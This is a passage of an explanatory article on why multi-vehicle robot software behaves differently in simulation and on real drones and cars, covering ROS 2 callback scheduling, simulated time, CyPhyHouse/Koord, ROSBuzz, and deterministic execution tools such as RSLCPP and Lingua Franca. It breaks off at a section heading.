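# The simulation-to-reality gap in multi-vehicle software that runs unchanged in both

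## What simulation and vehicles share, and what is replaced

Multi-vehicle software lets several robots, drones or cars work together, for example to divide deliveries among a fleet, hold a formation, or decide which car enters a junction first. Usually each vehicle runs its own copy of the program and exchanges radio messages with the others. A mistake in the program can wreck several vehicles at once, so developers first test it in a simulator, which computes how the vehicles would move and what their sensors would measure.

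Simulators and vehicles have often run different programs. Hönig, Tavakoli and Ayanian noted in *Seamless Robot Simulation Integration for Education* that bugs can then appear in one and not the other. Several research groups have therefore built tools that run the same coordination code in both. Sharing the code removes the errors that come from writing it twice, but a system can still behave differently in simulation than on physical hardware. Where this simulation-to-reality gap can arise depends on which parts of the software stay the same and which parts the simulator replaces.

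### The layers of the software

The system can be divided into four layers. The top layer is the application code, which decides what each vehicle does, such as which point to visit, when to wait and which vehicle to follow. Teams either write this code by hand or train a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a vehicle's observations into actions. Below the application code, the middleware passes messages between programs and connects them to sensors and motors. The third layer is a low-level controller, which turns a command such as "go to this point" into motor speeds many times a second. The bottom layer is the physical vehicle, with its mass, its wheels or rotors and its radio.

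A simulator replaces the lowest layers of the system, starting with the vehicle and its surroundings and often including part of the controller. It gives the middleware computed positions, where a real system would provide measured ones. Gazebo, a widely used open-source simulator, does this with a three-dimensional physics model of each vehicle.

The most widely used robot middleware is ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2). A ROS 2 system consists of nodes, which are separate programs that exchange messages on named topics. According to *Concepts*, an overview in the official ROS 2 documentation, publishing and subscribing are anonymous. For example, a node that steers a drone subscribes to a topic that carries positions, but receives no information about which program publishes them. Either a camera system or the simulator Gazebo can publish the positions, so engineers can exchange one for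 the other without changing the steering node.

A node does its work in callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer fires. The ROS 2 executor decides which waiting callback runs next. According to ROS 2's *Executors*, it runs callbacks on one or more operating system threads, so callbacks may have to wait for the same thread.

Simulated time is a clock that the simulator advances, and it may run faster or slower than the wall clock, or stop. The real-time factor is the simulated time elapsed divided by the wall-clock time elapsed, so at a factor of 0.5, one simulated second takes two real ones. Developers sometimes want this control for its own sake, and *Clock and Time* (Foote, 2018), a design article for ROS 2, gives the example of playing back recorded data faster, slower, or step by step. In the usual arrangement, as described in *Time Synchronization and Sim-to-Real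 Best Practices* for the physics simulator Project Chrono, the simulator publishes its time on a topic, and ROS 2 nodes that start with a particular setting follow that topic instead of the wall clock. The same control software can then run against the simulator or against hardware.

In spring 2016, Hönig and his co-authors taught an undergraduate course at the University of Southern California using the simulator V-REP and the iRobot Create 2, a robot similar to a robotic vacuum cleaner but without the vacuum. Students wrote one Python script for both. For example, a two-line script sets both wheels to 100 mm/s and then sleeps for 10 seconds, which should move the robot one metre. On the real robot, the sleep command just waits. In V-REP, it makes the simulator compute steps until the simulated clock has advanced 10 seconds, however long that takes on the student's laptop. To make this work,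 Hönig and his colleagues wrote one interface for the robot and one for time, each with interchangeable versions for the simulator and the real robot. The student's script never refers to either version directly.

### One system in full: CyPhyHouse and its language Koord

CyPhyHouse, a toolchain from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, extends the idea to teams of different vehicles. *CyPhyHouse* (Ghosh, Jansch-Porto and colleagues, 2020) presents the toolchain and its vehicle trials, and *Koord* (Ghosh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) describes its programming language. The system connects to sensors and motors through ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2.

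The smallest Koord program, LineForm, spaces a group of drones evenly on a line between two end drones in about ten lines of code. Each robot writes its position into its own slot of a list that all the robots can read. Each robot except the two at the ends then sets its target to the midpoint between its two neighbours. The list is a shared variable, so the programmer reads and writes it as if the robots had one common memory, and the middleware sends the messages that keep the copies in agreement. Position and target are ports, which are fixed names that each type of vehicle implements with its own code for measuring its position and moving to a target.

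Time in Koord advances in rounds, which last 0.1 seconds by default. In each round, a robot executes at most one event, a block of code with a precondition and an effect. In the formal definition, the robots first execute their program steps, in any order and in zero time. The full length of the round then passes while the vehicles move, the sensor values change and the program's variables stay constant. When the next round begins, every robot has fresh sensor readings and the same values for the shared variables.

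This kind of execution, in which all vehicles act in common steps, is synchronous. In asynchronous execution, each vehicle acts when it is ready. Drona, a comparable framework for drones, uses asynchronous execution (Ghosh, Jansch-Porto et al., *CyPhyHouse* preprint, 2019).

The round model makes programs short and easy to reason about, and it also supports formal proofs about them. It holds on real machines only under certain conditions:

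- The program step must be so short that treating it as instantaneous does no harm.
- The length of the round must be a common multiple of the intervals at which the sensors and controllers report.
- Every change to a shared variable must reach every robot before the next round.
- The robots need a common clock, or a good imitation of one.

In the Koord paper, Ghosh and colleagues defended the first condition with an estimate. Their drone's processor runs at 1.4 GHz and its position sensor reports every 0.01 seconds. Even if a round lasts only 0.01 seconds, an event of 10,000 processor cycles takes up less than 0.1 per cent of it. The estimate suits a program like LineForm, but an event that searches for a path around other vehicles may need many more cycles and so take up more of the round. The third condition requires the user to choose a round longer than the time messages need to spread.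 Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged that such assumptions sidestep the problems of asynchrony and failure.

Each robot runs the compiled Python program as a loop. On each pass, it waits at a barrier until all the other robots have arrived, executes one event, and then sleeps for the length of a round. When a robot writes to a shared variable, it updates its own copy immediately and sends the write over Wi-Fi by UDP, a protocol that doesn't check whether data arrives. In the baseline version, a central server collects these writes, and every robot fetches the latest values before the next round starts. With this plain barrier, one robot that stops communicating holds up all the others.

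### Cars and drones that visit points without colliding

The main example program, Task, gives a team of vehicles a list of points in space. Exactly one vehicle must visit each point by staying within a small radius of it for a minimum time, and no two vehicles may ever come closer than a set safety distance. The program is shorter than 50 lines and has two events.

A robot without a task can run the first event, Assign. If every point has an owner, the robot stops. Otherwise it goes through the list, and for a point without an owner its planner computes a path from its current position. The robot compares this path with the routes that the other robots have shared. If the path is clear, the robot marks the point as its own, shares the path as its route and passes it to the controller. If not, it shares its current position as its route so that the others plan around it. The second event,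 Complete, becomes available when the controller reports arrival. The robot then gives up its route, shares its position and is free for the next point.

Two robots could look at the same list in the same round and both claim the same point. To prevent this, the programmer marks the claim as atomic, so only one robot may execute it in any round. When four robots are idle at once, the last waits until the fourth round to choose, a delay of at least 0.3 seconds at the default round length.

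Each vehicle reserves its whole path until it arrives, so the comparison of routes does not depend on when it passes any particular spot. A slow vehicle delays the others, but its slowness alone does not endanger them. For the check to keep vehicles safe, each one must stay close to the path it has shared, and the others must receive the message that shares it. A vehicle with an outdated copy of the routes could judge a path clear while another vehicle is already on it.

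Task does not refer to wheels or rotors. A configuration file specifies each robot's number, the device it runs on, the class that handles its motion, its path planner, and the topics that carry positions, waypoints and arrival signals. To move from simulated drones to a real car, or from three vehicles to four, the user edits this file and leaves the Koord program unchanged. The table lists what changes beneath the program.

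| Part | On the vehicles | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Compiled Koord program | The same |
| Shared variables | UDP messages over Wi-Fi | The same messages, over a local network or between ports of one machine |
| Motion | ArduPilot autopilot on the quadcopter; a predictive controller on the car | Controllers for the Gazebo models, with a simplified version for faster runs |
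| Vehicle | Quadcopter 40 cm across; small racing car | Gazebo models of a quadcopter and a racing car |
| Position | Eight Vicon motion-capture cameras | Coordinates straight from Gazebo |
| Computer | Raspberry Pi 3 B+ on the quadcopter, NVIDIA TX2 on the car | A workstation or laptop that can run all the robots, one process for each |

Motion differs considerably between vehicles. A car cannot move sideways, so its planner must find a path with curves the steering can follow. The quadcopter's planner assumes straight lines between points. In the simulator, a new target for the quadcopter produces a velocity command in the desired direction, while the same target for the car triggers path planning and a sequence of steering commands.

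Ghosh and colleagues ran Task more than 100 times with different mixes of cars and quadcopters, up to four vehicles at once, in an arena 7 by 8 metres and 3 metres high. In a run with two of each, several vehicles moved at once when their routes were clear, and at other times one or none moved while the rest waited for a free path. Three vehicles took about 110 seconds on average to cover 20 points, and four took about 90 seconds, averaged over 70 runs. Dividing the work perfectly among four vehicles would have cut the time to about 83 seconds. Blocked paths, which the team saw more often with more vehicles, are a likely reason for the difference.

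The team reported zero failures, provided that all vehicles were on a single wireless network with little or no packet loss. This proviso excludes the network conditions under which a robot might act on an old route, and the paper does not state whether any run violated it. The team also did not compare how long the same task took in the simulator and in the arena. The trials are good evidence that the program runs unchanged on real cars and drones, but they do not measure the size of the gap, and a hundred runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

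### Other systems with the same aim

The boundary in *StarL* (2015), an earlier Java framework, is in almost the same place. The top three of its five layers are portable, and the simulator replaces the bottom two. On hardware, Android phones steer iRobot Create robots. The main example is a junction where vehicles must agree on which of them may enter each part of the crossing. *StarL* exposes more failures to the programmer than Koord does. Requests for exclusive access to part of the junction can fail, as can motion commands, and the program can read a flag for each. In the simulator, the user can set message delays, message losses and robot crashes, and can include hostile robots. Like Koord, *StarL* comes with formal proofs.

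A third approach uses Buzz, a language for swarms, which are groups of robots that all run the same program and have no fixed leader. *From design to deployment* (St-Onge, Varadharajan and colleagues, 2020) presents ROSBuzz, a ROS node containing the Buzz virtual machine, which executes compiled Buzz scripts. The same script runs unmodified in the simulator and in the field. At every step, the virtual machine processes incoming messages, updates the sensor values, runs the script's control step, sends outgoing messages and updates the motor commands.

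In Buzz, robots share data through a table, and each robot keeps its own copy. Each entry carries a time stamp and the number of the robot that last changed it. Neighbours pass entries on until all copies agree, so no central server is needed. Buzz also has a barrier, but a robot that waits too long gives up and returns to a safe state.

A developer first tries a script in ARGoS, a light simulator that can handle thousands of robots but models their motion only crudely. The developer then moves to Gazebo, where a laptop could run 50 simulated drones smoothly. In Gazebo, the user can set a relay program to drop or delay messages between robots, or to limit their communication range. With six simulated robots and no message losses, a task-allocation script brought every robot to its place in under 30 seconds. With 90 per cent of messages lost, an average of 70 per cent of the robots reached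 their places, and only half did in the worst run. The team then ran the script outdoors in four missions, all successful, with five or six vehicles each and a backup pilot for every robot. The vehicles were drones, plus a ground rover in three of the missions.

### What the same code cannot carry over

The same application code runs on different platforms in simulation and on the vehicles, so its execution time differs. A workstation and a Raspberry Pi take different amounts of time to process the same event, and in the simulator all the robots may have to share one machine's processors. Latency, the delay between a cause and its effect, therefore differs between the two settings, as does jitter, the variation in that delay. The round model treats program steps as instantaneous in both.

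The duration of motion also changes. In the ROSBuzz field missions, the first robot took more than 150 seconds to join because it had to wait until the whole fleet had taken off and passed the barrier. The simulated fleet of six finished in under 30 seconds. The formations and starting conditions differed, so the ratio of these times does not measure the gap, but a script that depended on the simulated timing would probably have failed in the field.

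Radio behaviour is harder to copy because a simulator has no physical radio. CyPhyHouse sends real network packets in simulation, which tests the messaging code, but the packets don't travel by radio between moving vehicles. Simulators that do model the radio often use a fixed radius for communication range, the distance within which one vehicle's messages reach another. Outdoors, St-Onge and colleagues found that robots on the ground or just taking off received fewer of their neighbours' messages than robots in flight, and they attributed this to uneven ground deflecting radio waves.

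Vehicle dynamics, or how a vehicle's body responds to forces and commands, also differ from the model. In a second ROSBuzz experiment, with five drones, gusts of wind pushed some outside the boundary the team had set. In the California course, a controller that followed a wall well in V-REP needed new settings on the real robot. Even a faithful model can reveal a mismatch, as when the Koord team's analysis found that their simulated car might stray too far from its planned path in a sharp turn, while the drone stayed close.

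Sensing also differs between simulation and vehicles. CyPhyHouse kept this difference small by using cameras that locate a vehicle to within a millimetre, which few places outside a laboratory have. The students in California had cheaper sensors. V-REP computed a sonar reading by checking whether an object lay inside a cone, whereas the real sonar gave noisy values that varied with the wall's material, the angle and small gaps. Position estimates from counting wheel turns were much more accurate in simulation than on the floor, because the simulated wheels never skidded.

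## How processor scheduling changes what the program does

A slower processor only delays the result of a program that does one calculation and stops. In vehicle software, many callbacks pass each other messages, so the time one takes also determines which data the next one uses. The same code with the same inputs can therefore produce different commands on two computers, or in two runs on one computer.

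### How a slow detection leads to an older image

*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, Uppsala University, 2026) uses a small ROS 2 application to explain the problem. A camera node captures an image every 10 milliseconds (ms). The Detector node runs whenever an image arrives and publishes the objects it finds. One callback in the Planner node stores the latest objects, and another runs every 20 ms on a timer and computes a command from whatever objects are stored at that moment.

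In one run, Detector finishes with image 3 before Planner's timer fires at 40 ms, so Planner computes its command from image 3. In another run, Detector takes a little longer and its result arrives after the timer fires, so Planner uses image 2. The code and the images are the same in both runs, and every message arrives.

Suppose an obstacle first appears in image 3, which the camera captures at 30 ms. If detection takes 8 ms, the result is ready when Planner's timer fires at 40 ms, and the vehicle starts to brake then. If detection takes 12 ms, the vehicle starts to brake at 60 ms, when the timer next fires. The extra 4 ms of computation delays braking by 20 ms because Planner reads the stored objects only when its timer fires. Huang and colleagues point out that a fault caused by the older image may not appear when developers repeat the test, so finding the cause may take many runs.

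Detection times vary because Detector shares the processor with other programs and the processor changes speed. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes experiments on an open-source software stack for self-driving cars. In these experiments, hyperthreading, in which a processor core runs two threads at once, and a variable clock speed both made timer callbacks start late and lengthened end-to-end latency, the delay from the start of a chain of callbacks to its final output.

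The order in which the executor runs callbacks also has a large effect on latency. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports a test on a benchmark modelled on Autoware, an open-source driving stack. The test measured latency along the chain of callbacks from two lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) to the node that estimates collisions. Changing the executor's scheduling rule cut the worst-case latency by 63 per cent compared with the default executor, to under 25 ms.

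### Three sources of variation in ROS 2

ROS 2 decides what to run next based on when messages arrive and timers fire in physical time. The same inputs can therefore lead to different behaviour, which is called nondeterminism. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces three kinds of nondeterminism to this design.

The order of callbacks within a node can change, because when several messages arrive at almost the same time, the executor starts with whichever callback is ready first. Teper and his co-authors measured this on the Autoware reference system, a synthetic benchmark of 24 nodes that imitates the processing chain of a self-driving car. They ran it 20 times for 60 seconds each on one desktop computer. Its planning node subscribes to six topics and produces a plan every 100 ms. For each of the 15 possible pairs of subscriptions,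 they recorded which callback ran first in each 100 ms interval. For 12 pairs, the share of intervals in which a given callback ran first shifted by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the callback that ran first in nearly every interval of one run came second in nearly every interval of another. A developer who saw only one run could easily conclude that the order was fixed.

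When data reach a node by two paths, the order in which the node processes them can also vary. In a second test, a timer in node A triggered nodes B and C. Each computed for a random time of up to 10 ms and sent its result to node D. D processed the result from B first in 49.0 per cent of cases. Teper and colleagues describe a possible consequence from an earlier study of Autoware. If a car is to stop and then reverse, and the software processes the reverse signal before the car has stopped, the car may try to reverse at high speed.

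A timer starts when its node finishes initialising, and ROS 2 has no mechanism to align timers in different nodes, so the offsets between them are arbitrary. In the Autoware reference system, the lidar node and the planning node each have a 100 ms timer, and lidar data wait at the planner until the planner's timer next fires. The wait depends on the offset between the two timers. After the first five seconds, the mean latency from lidar to control signal was 2.8 ms in one run and 87.4 ms in another, with the same code on the same computer.

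Vehicles in a fleet start up separately, so their timers have arbitrary offsets too. Suppose two drones each broadcast their position every 100 ms and check their separation every 100 ms. Even with instant radio messages, one drone may act on a position that is almost 100 ms old. If the distance between them is shrinking at 5 metres per second, it can shrink by up to half a metre in that time. Koord's barrier removes most of this offset by synchronising the robots at the start of every round, but they must all wait for the slowest.

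### What simulated time does to computation time

A simulator also distorts how long computations take. When ROS 2 nodes follow the simulator's clock, a computation that takes *c* milliseconds of wall-clock time takes *r × c* milliseconds of simulated time, where *r* is the real-time factor. If a detection takes 40 ms on a drone's processor and 5 ms on a workstation, the simulated drone detects objects eight times too fast at a real-time factor of 1. At a factor of 0.5, the detection takes only 2.5 ms of simulated time. A factor of 8 would match the drone, but only for this callback, because other callbacks speed up by different ratios on the workstation.

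If the simulator stops its clock while the software computes, the computation takes no simulated time. Simulators do this deliberately in lockstep mode, in which the clock advances only with each sensor update. According to *PX4 Lockstep Mode*, a documentation page for the drone simulator Project AirSim, lockstep lets the PX4 autopilot behave normally on a machine too slow for real time, or after a developer has paused the simulator in a debugger. This keeps a slow simulator from affecting the test, but it also hides how long the same software would take on the vehicle. Gazebo also has a lockstep mode, which synchronises the sensor outputs but does not control the order of callbacks in the rest of the software (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, *RSLCPP*, 2026).

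The real-time factor of the CyPhyHouse simulator fell as drones were added. Ghosh and colleagues measured it on a 32-core workstation while running LineForm with 6, 8, 10 and 12 drones, and a program that forms a square with 9 and 16. Processor load, memory use and the number of threads grew in proportion to the number of drones. With 16 drones, the simulation had more than 1,400 ROS topics and 1,600 threads. The number of packets each robot received per second also grew with team size, so total message traffic grew with the square of team size. All this work competes with the application code for the same processor cores.

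The effect of simulation speed on a Koord program depends on which clock paces the rounds. When Gazebo runs at half speed and the wall clock paces the rounds, the drones fly only half as far in each round as they would in reality. If the simulated clock paces them instead, the program has 0.2 seconds of wall-clock time to complete a round of 0.1 simulated seconds. In both cases the program's task is easier than it would be on the vehicles, while a simulator that runs faster than real time makes it harder.

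Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues (2026), in *aerial-autonomy-stack*, simulated one to six drones on a laptop-class workstation with a framework that uses ROS 2 and Gazebo. The drones ran one of two open-source autopilots, PX4 or ArduPilot. In some runs, every drone also had a camera with object detection and a lidar with position tracking. The table shows the average real-time factor.

| Drones | PX4, no sensors | PX4, camera and lidar | ArduPilot, no sensors | ArduPilot, camera and lidar |
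|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.56 | 10.49 | 8.35 | 8.39 |
| 2 | 9.39 | 6.05 | 6.84 | 4.40 |
| 4 | 4.97 | 2.76 | 3.44 | 2.09 |
| 6 | 3.19 | 1.74 | 1.82 | 1.22 |

The team presents these figures as a success, since even six drones with sensors run faster than real time. However, the software's apparent speed also depends on the size of the fleet. With PX4 and both sensors, a callback that needs 10 ms of wall-clock time takes about 105 ms of simulated time with one drone and about 17 ms with six, if the busier machine still runs it as quickly. An engineer who adds drones in such a simulator to test how a coordination program handles a larger fleet therefore also changes the program's apparent speed.

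Panerati and colleagues set all their nodes to follow the simulated clock, because nodes that mix simulated and real time when the simulation runs fast would reject sensor data as out of date, making the drones unstable. The team also capped the speed-up factor at 15 to avoid jitter. Neither measure makes a computation take as long as it would on the drone.

### A lidar program that fails on a small processor

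Sagmeister and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, measured how much the computer alone can change a result. They ran KISS-ICP, a lidar odometry program that estimates how far a vehicle has moved by aligning successive laser scans. They replayed the same recorded drive from a public dataset 100 times on each computer and measured the error of the estimated positions. To imitate a robot with limited computing power, they gave the program only as many parallel threads as it needed to complete the drive reliably.

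Under ordinary ROS 2, the error was the same in every run on the AMD Ryzen 9 7950X, a fast desktop processor, but varied considerably between runs on two server processors. On the ARM Cortex-A72, a small four-core processor, the estimate drifted away from the true path and did not recover. This processor could not keep up with the scans. The program's queue held only one scan, so each new scan replaced any still waiting, and the processor had to align scans taken further apart.

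A developer who tested only on the desktop would have seen 100 identical successes. Those results don't show how the program would run on the small processor, and their lack of variation gives no warning of a problem there.

### Why rare delays matter more than the average

Average computation time is often a poor guide to whether a vehicle remains stable. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that the worst-case latency often decides the outcome in racing. A car's steering controller might usually receive a position that is 10 ms old, but occasionally receive one that is 60 ms old because of a burst of other work. At 20 metres per second, the extra 50 ms puts that position another metre behind the car. Near the limit of tyre grip, one such error can start a skid.

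They add that many simulators update synchronously and use fixed computation times, so these bursts never occur in them. A controller that ranks first in simulation may then do worse than its rivals on the real car, which they call a performance flip. To check for this, they recommend gradually adding delay in the simulator and plotting the controller's stability. They expect a cliff, where delay has little effect up to some point and then causes a sudden loss of control. Their curve is an illustration and the paper has no new measurements, so the cliff's position and steepness still have to be measured for each vehicle.

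The Autoware measurements support the concern about averages. After start-up, the mean latency of a run was as low as 2.8 ms, but individual delays reached 101.8 ms in the worst run. During start-up, while nodes were discovering each other, the longest delay was 1,455 ms.

When a team waits for its slowest member, delays become more common as the team grows. If each vehicle overruns its time in 1 per cent of rounds, independently of the others, a team of ten has at least one overrun in about 10 per cent of its rounds (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

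### Running every callback in one fixed order

RSLCPP, a library by Sagmeister and colleagues, makes simulations repeatable by removing the processor's influence on the order of callbacks. It loads all the nodes into one process with a single thread. The executor runs all ready callbacks, first come, first served, including those that other callbacks trigger. The simulated clock jumps to the next timer only when no callbacks are left. A slow callback makes the simulation take longer in real time, but it cannot change the order.

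One test of whether processor scheduling changes the results used a set of connected nodes, each holding a number. Every callback scrambled its node's number using its own identifier, the simulated time and any incoming data, so a single change in the order of callbacks would change the final numbers. Each callback also slept for a random time of up to 20 ms. The test ran 100 times on each of six processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, and all 600 runs ended with identical numbers. The lidar odometry program also gave the same result on every processor.

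Those identical results include the Cortex-A72, on which the same program had diverged under ordinary ROS 2. RSLCPP waits as long as a callback needs, so its results don't show that the processor is too slow. A developer can restore latency by setting RSLCPP to hold each message for a fixed time before publishing it. The output is then late, as it would be on the vehicle, but the callback still finishes in zero simulated time and is free when the next scan arrives, so no scan is skipped. The injected delay reproduces a slow processor's latency but not the overload that made the odometry diverge.

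The method has other limits. A callback that waits for a reply from another node stops the whole simulation, and callbacks that trigger each other in an endless loop without delay keep the clock from advancing. The team tested repeatability but offers no proof of it. They designed RSLCPP for debugging and automated testing, not for use on vehicles.

### Ordering events by logical time

Lingua Franca, a programming language for coordinating concurrent software, can also enforce the order on a running system. The program assigns each event a logical time, and the runtime processes events in that order. If two events for the same component have the same logical time, the runtime follows an order fixed in the program. Teper and colleagues built a tool that generates a Lingua Franca program from the source code of an existing ROS 2 application. The generated program calls the original callbacks,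 unchanged, in place of the ROS 2 executor.

A connection between components can carry a logical delay. In the test with nodes A, B, C and D, a delay of 1 ms on each connection gives the results from B and C the same logical time at D, 2 ms after A's timer. D then always processes the result from B first, even if the result from C arrives first. The runtime also waits until the wall clock reaches an event's logical time before processing it, so the logical delays determine the real timing.

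On the Autoware reference system, each of the 15 pairs of callbacks ran in the same order in all 20 runs. The mean latency was 100.8 to 100.9 ms in every run, longer than in any run under ordinary ROS 2. Both 100 ms timers now fire at the same logical instants, so each set of lidar data arrives just too late for the planner and waits a full period. Developers can shift the planner's timer by a few milliseconds, which should shorten the wait, but Teper and his co-authors did not test this. Even without the shift, the worst case was about 102 ms, almost the same as under ordinary ROS 2. A vehicle that has to be safe at a latency of 102 ms therefore loses some average performance but becomes more predictable.

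The main design decision is how long to make the logical delays. In the four-node test, the researchers raised the total delay on each path from 0 to 25 ms. Median latency rose from about 10 to 27 ms, while its standard deviation fell from about 2.4 ms to under 0.1 ms once the delay reached 20 ms. With no logical delay, a component waits until the data arrive. A delay equal to the longest observed latency keeps almost every message on time. If the delay is set to the average latency instead, the system responds faster but some messages arrive late. Lingua Franca can detect late messages, and the programmer can add code that issues a warning, runs a recovery routine or stops the program.

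The tool cannot convert ROS 2 programs in which several publishers share a topic, callbacks block while waiting for a reply, or the program's structure changes while it runs. Fleet software often has these features. For example, vehicles may all publish their positions on one topic, which would have to be split into one topic per vehicle, and vehicles may join or leave during a mission.

To coordinate several machines, Lingua Franca uses a central program that lets each machine advance to a given logical time only when no earlier message can still reach it. A vehicle that loses contact with this program cannot get permission to advance, much as a robot that stops communicating holds up the others at Koord's barrier. The published tests ran on a single desktop computer, so they don't measure the overhead of this coordination over radio.

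### Fixing when each callback reads and writes

The Uppsala group's scheme fixes when callbacks communicate but not when they compute. Each callback reads its inputs when it is activated and writes its outputs after a fixed computation delay, even if it finishes earlier. Each message then arrives after a fixed transport delay. AUTOSAR, a standard for car software, has a similar rule for components that run on timers, but the Uppsala scheme also covers callbacks that start when a message arrives.

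In the detector example, the computation delay is 25 ms and the transport delay to Planner is 4 ms. When Detector activates at 30 ms, it writes its result at 55 ms, even if the computation finishes at 37 ms or pauses halfway to let another program run. The result arrives at 59 ms, and Planner uses it at 60 ms in every run. The drawback is that the camera captured the image at 20 ms, so it is 40 ms old when Planner uses the result, whereas a fast Detector under ordinary ROS 2 could supply a result from a much fresher image.

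If Detector published nothing when it found no objects, the number of times Planner's storing callback runs would depend on what the camera sees. The scheme therefore sends an empty record whenever a callback has nothing to publish, so the timetable of every activation is known before the run starts.

Huang and colleagues prove that this makes the application deterministic. By their theorem, the sequence of activations, the times at which they read and write, and which record each one reads depend only on the application's structure, its timers and the chosen delays. The contents of the messages depend only on these, the initial values of the nodes' variables and the functions that the callbacks compute. The behaviour is therefore independent of the scheduling and the computer. The proof goes through the activations in time order. Every computation delay is greater than zero, so each activation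 follows from a timer or from a message that an earlier activation wrote. If the earlier activations are the same in every run, the next one is too.

The theorem assumes that a callback's output depends only on its input message, the current time and its node's variables. A callback that draws unseeded random numbers or reads the wall clock directly breaks this assumption. The scheme also needs a fixed application structure and at most one publisher per topic within each node. Unlike the Lingua Franca tool, it allows several nodes to publish on the same topic, because it ranks simultaneous messages by a fixed numbering of their senders.

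### What must hold on the vehicle

In the Uppsala simulator, computations always finish within their fixed delays, because simulated time advances only as far as the software allows. On a vehicle, time doesn't wait, and the theorem carries over only under these conditions:

- Each callback must finish within its computation delay. This includes the time it waits for the processor and for earlier callbacks of the same node.
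- Each message must arrive within its transport delay, even after allowing for any disagreement between the clocks of sender and receiver.
- The callbacks must compute the same functions on the vehicle's processor as in the simulator.
- The software on the vehicle must hold every output back until its writing time.

The need for clocks to agree is easy to overlook. If a message takes at most *L* milliseconds and the clocks of two vehicles differ by at most *e*, the transport delay must be at least *L + e*. Suppose Detector and Planner run on different vehicles. Detector sends its result when its clock reads 55 ms, the message takes 3 ms, and Planner's clock is 2 ms ahead. The result arrives when Planner's clock reads 60 ms, just as Planner computes its command. It is 1 ms late, even though the message stayed within the network's 4 ms limit. Over radio, the maximum message delay is also hard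 to bound.

Even with a fixed timetable, the functions themselves can produce different results in simulation and on the drone. In the framework by Panerati and colleagues, the object detector runs on different software libraries on the workstation and on the drone's NVIDIA Jetson computer, and the drone's version stores the network's weights at reduced precision. Its results may therefore differ slightly from those in the simulator, sometimes by enough to move a faint object's score across the detection threshold.

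Holding back the outputs on the vehicle requires software that the Uppsala group has not yet built. Their simulator imposes the timetable on existing ROS 2 code, and they describe generating code that preserves the validated behaviour on the target platform as a remaining final step. If a team tests with the scheme and then flies with the ordinary ROS 2 executor, a detection that finishes at 37 ms goes out at once. The planner may then compute its command at 40 ms from that detection, which it would not yet have received in any simulated run. Fresher data usually help, but the simulation did not test this behaviour, even though every computation finished in time.

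Whether computations finish in time depends mostly on the onboard computer. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) surveys what disturbs the timing of large AI models on robots, including irregular delays from the operating system, competition for a shared graphics processor, slowdowns when the computer overheats, and clocks that drift apart during long missions. Learned policies of this size are therefore the components least likely to keep to a fixed delay.

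Engineers can measure the delays before flight by connecting the real onboard computer to the simulator. In one set-up that Panerati and colleagues describe, a workstation simulates the drones and sends camera images by cable to the real Jetson computers, which run the software and return commands. The team can also replace the cable between the drones' computers with the real radios. Such tests reveal when an object detector overheats the computer or runs too slowly, but a delay longer than any observed in testing may still occur in flight. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a review of timing research, concludes that no combination of existing methods can yet fully guarantee the safety of a driving system as a whole.

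### Does a repeatable simulation test too little?

If the vehicles run ordinary ROS 2, a deterministic simulation shows only one of the orders in which events will occur on them. In the four-node test, node D processed the result from C first about half the time under ordinary ROS 2, and never under Lingua Franca. If D had a fault that appeared only when C came first, the deterministic simulation would pass every time, but the fault would appear on the vehicles within seconds. An ordinary simulation would probably have exposed it.

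An ordinary simulation samples the execution orders that the workstation produces under its own load, so it doesn't fairly represent what happens on the vehicles either. In the odometry test, ordinary ROS 2 gave 100 identical results on the fast desktop and did not reveal the failure on the small processor, just as a deterministic simulator would not have. Ordinary simulation has the advantage of sometimes producing an unexpected order by chance, but the developer may be unable to reproduce it.

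A deterministic simulator lets the developer vary the execution order on purpose. All three tools take delays as settings, so a team can run the same mission with a slow detector, a slow planner or a different offset between two vehicles, and exactly repeat any run that fails. Speed matters because this takes many runs. Huang and colleagues simulated 64 vehicles, each a copy of the Autoware reference system, that exchanged the objects they detected. Ten simulated seconds took 228 seconds when callbacks ran one at a time and 1.0 second on 256 processor cores. The speedup comes from using the known timetable to find callbacks that can run in parallel. At these speeds, testing a thousand different sets of delays would take about 17 minutes in parallel, rather than 63 hours.

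The six subscriptions of the Autoware planner can run in 720 (6!) different orders in every 100 ms interval, and the order may change from one interval to the next, so even a thousand runs cover few of the possibilities. A run with constant delays tends to repeat the same pattern throughout, so it misses faults that appear when the order switches in mid-mission. To find those faults, the simulator would have to choose a new random delay for each message, and record the random number generator's starting value so that the run can be repeated. Model checking covers more by examining every order in a simplified model of the program, but the program must be small enough to allow this.

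If a vehicle enforces the tested timetable, its software runs in a different order only when something is late. Tests can then focus on lateness, for example by delaying one message beyond its limit and checking that the vehicle slows down or stops. Mohr, in a master's thesis, instead simulates the computer system along with the physics and keeps the two in step. The results then don't depend on the machine that runs the simulation, and the simulated software can still be slow. How closely such a simulation matches a particular vehicle depends on how well it models that vehicle's processor.

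## Vehicles that finish their moves at different times

Vehicles take different times to move, even when every computation finishes on time. A robot already rolling covers the next metre sooner than one starting from rest, and turning adds time. Many simulators ignore these differences. They take one action from every vehicle, compute the combined result in a single step, and only then accept the next set of actions, so all vehicles finish each move at the same instant.

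On physical hardware, some vehicles are still moving when others are ready for their next action. Suppose robot A has to leave a doorway so that robot B can drive in. In the simulator, A leaves and B enters in the same step. On hardware, A has to turn first, and B reaches the doorway while A is still in it. This combination of the team's positions, called a joint state, never occurred in the simulator. A hand-written program may have no rule for it, and a trained policy was not trained on it. Running callbacks in a fixed order does not help, because the difference comes from the motors and wheels.

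The Koord program Task avoids the problem by reserving each vehicle's whole path until that vehicle arrives, but this makes the others wait. Teams that share space more closely need another solution.

### Robots that trained in step

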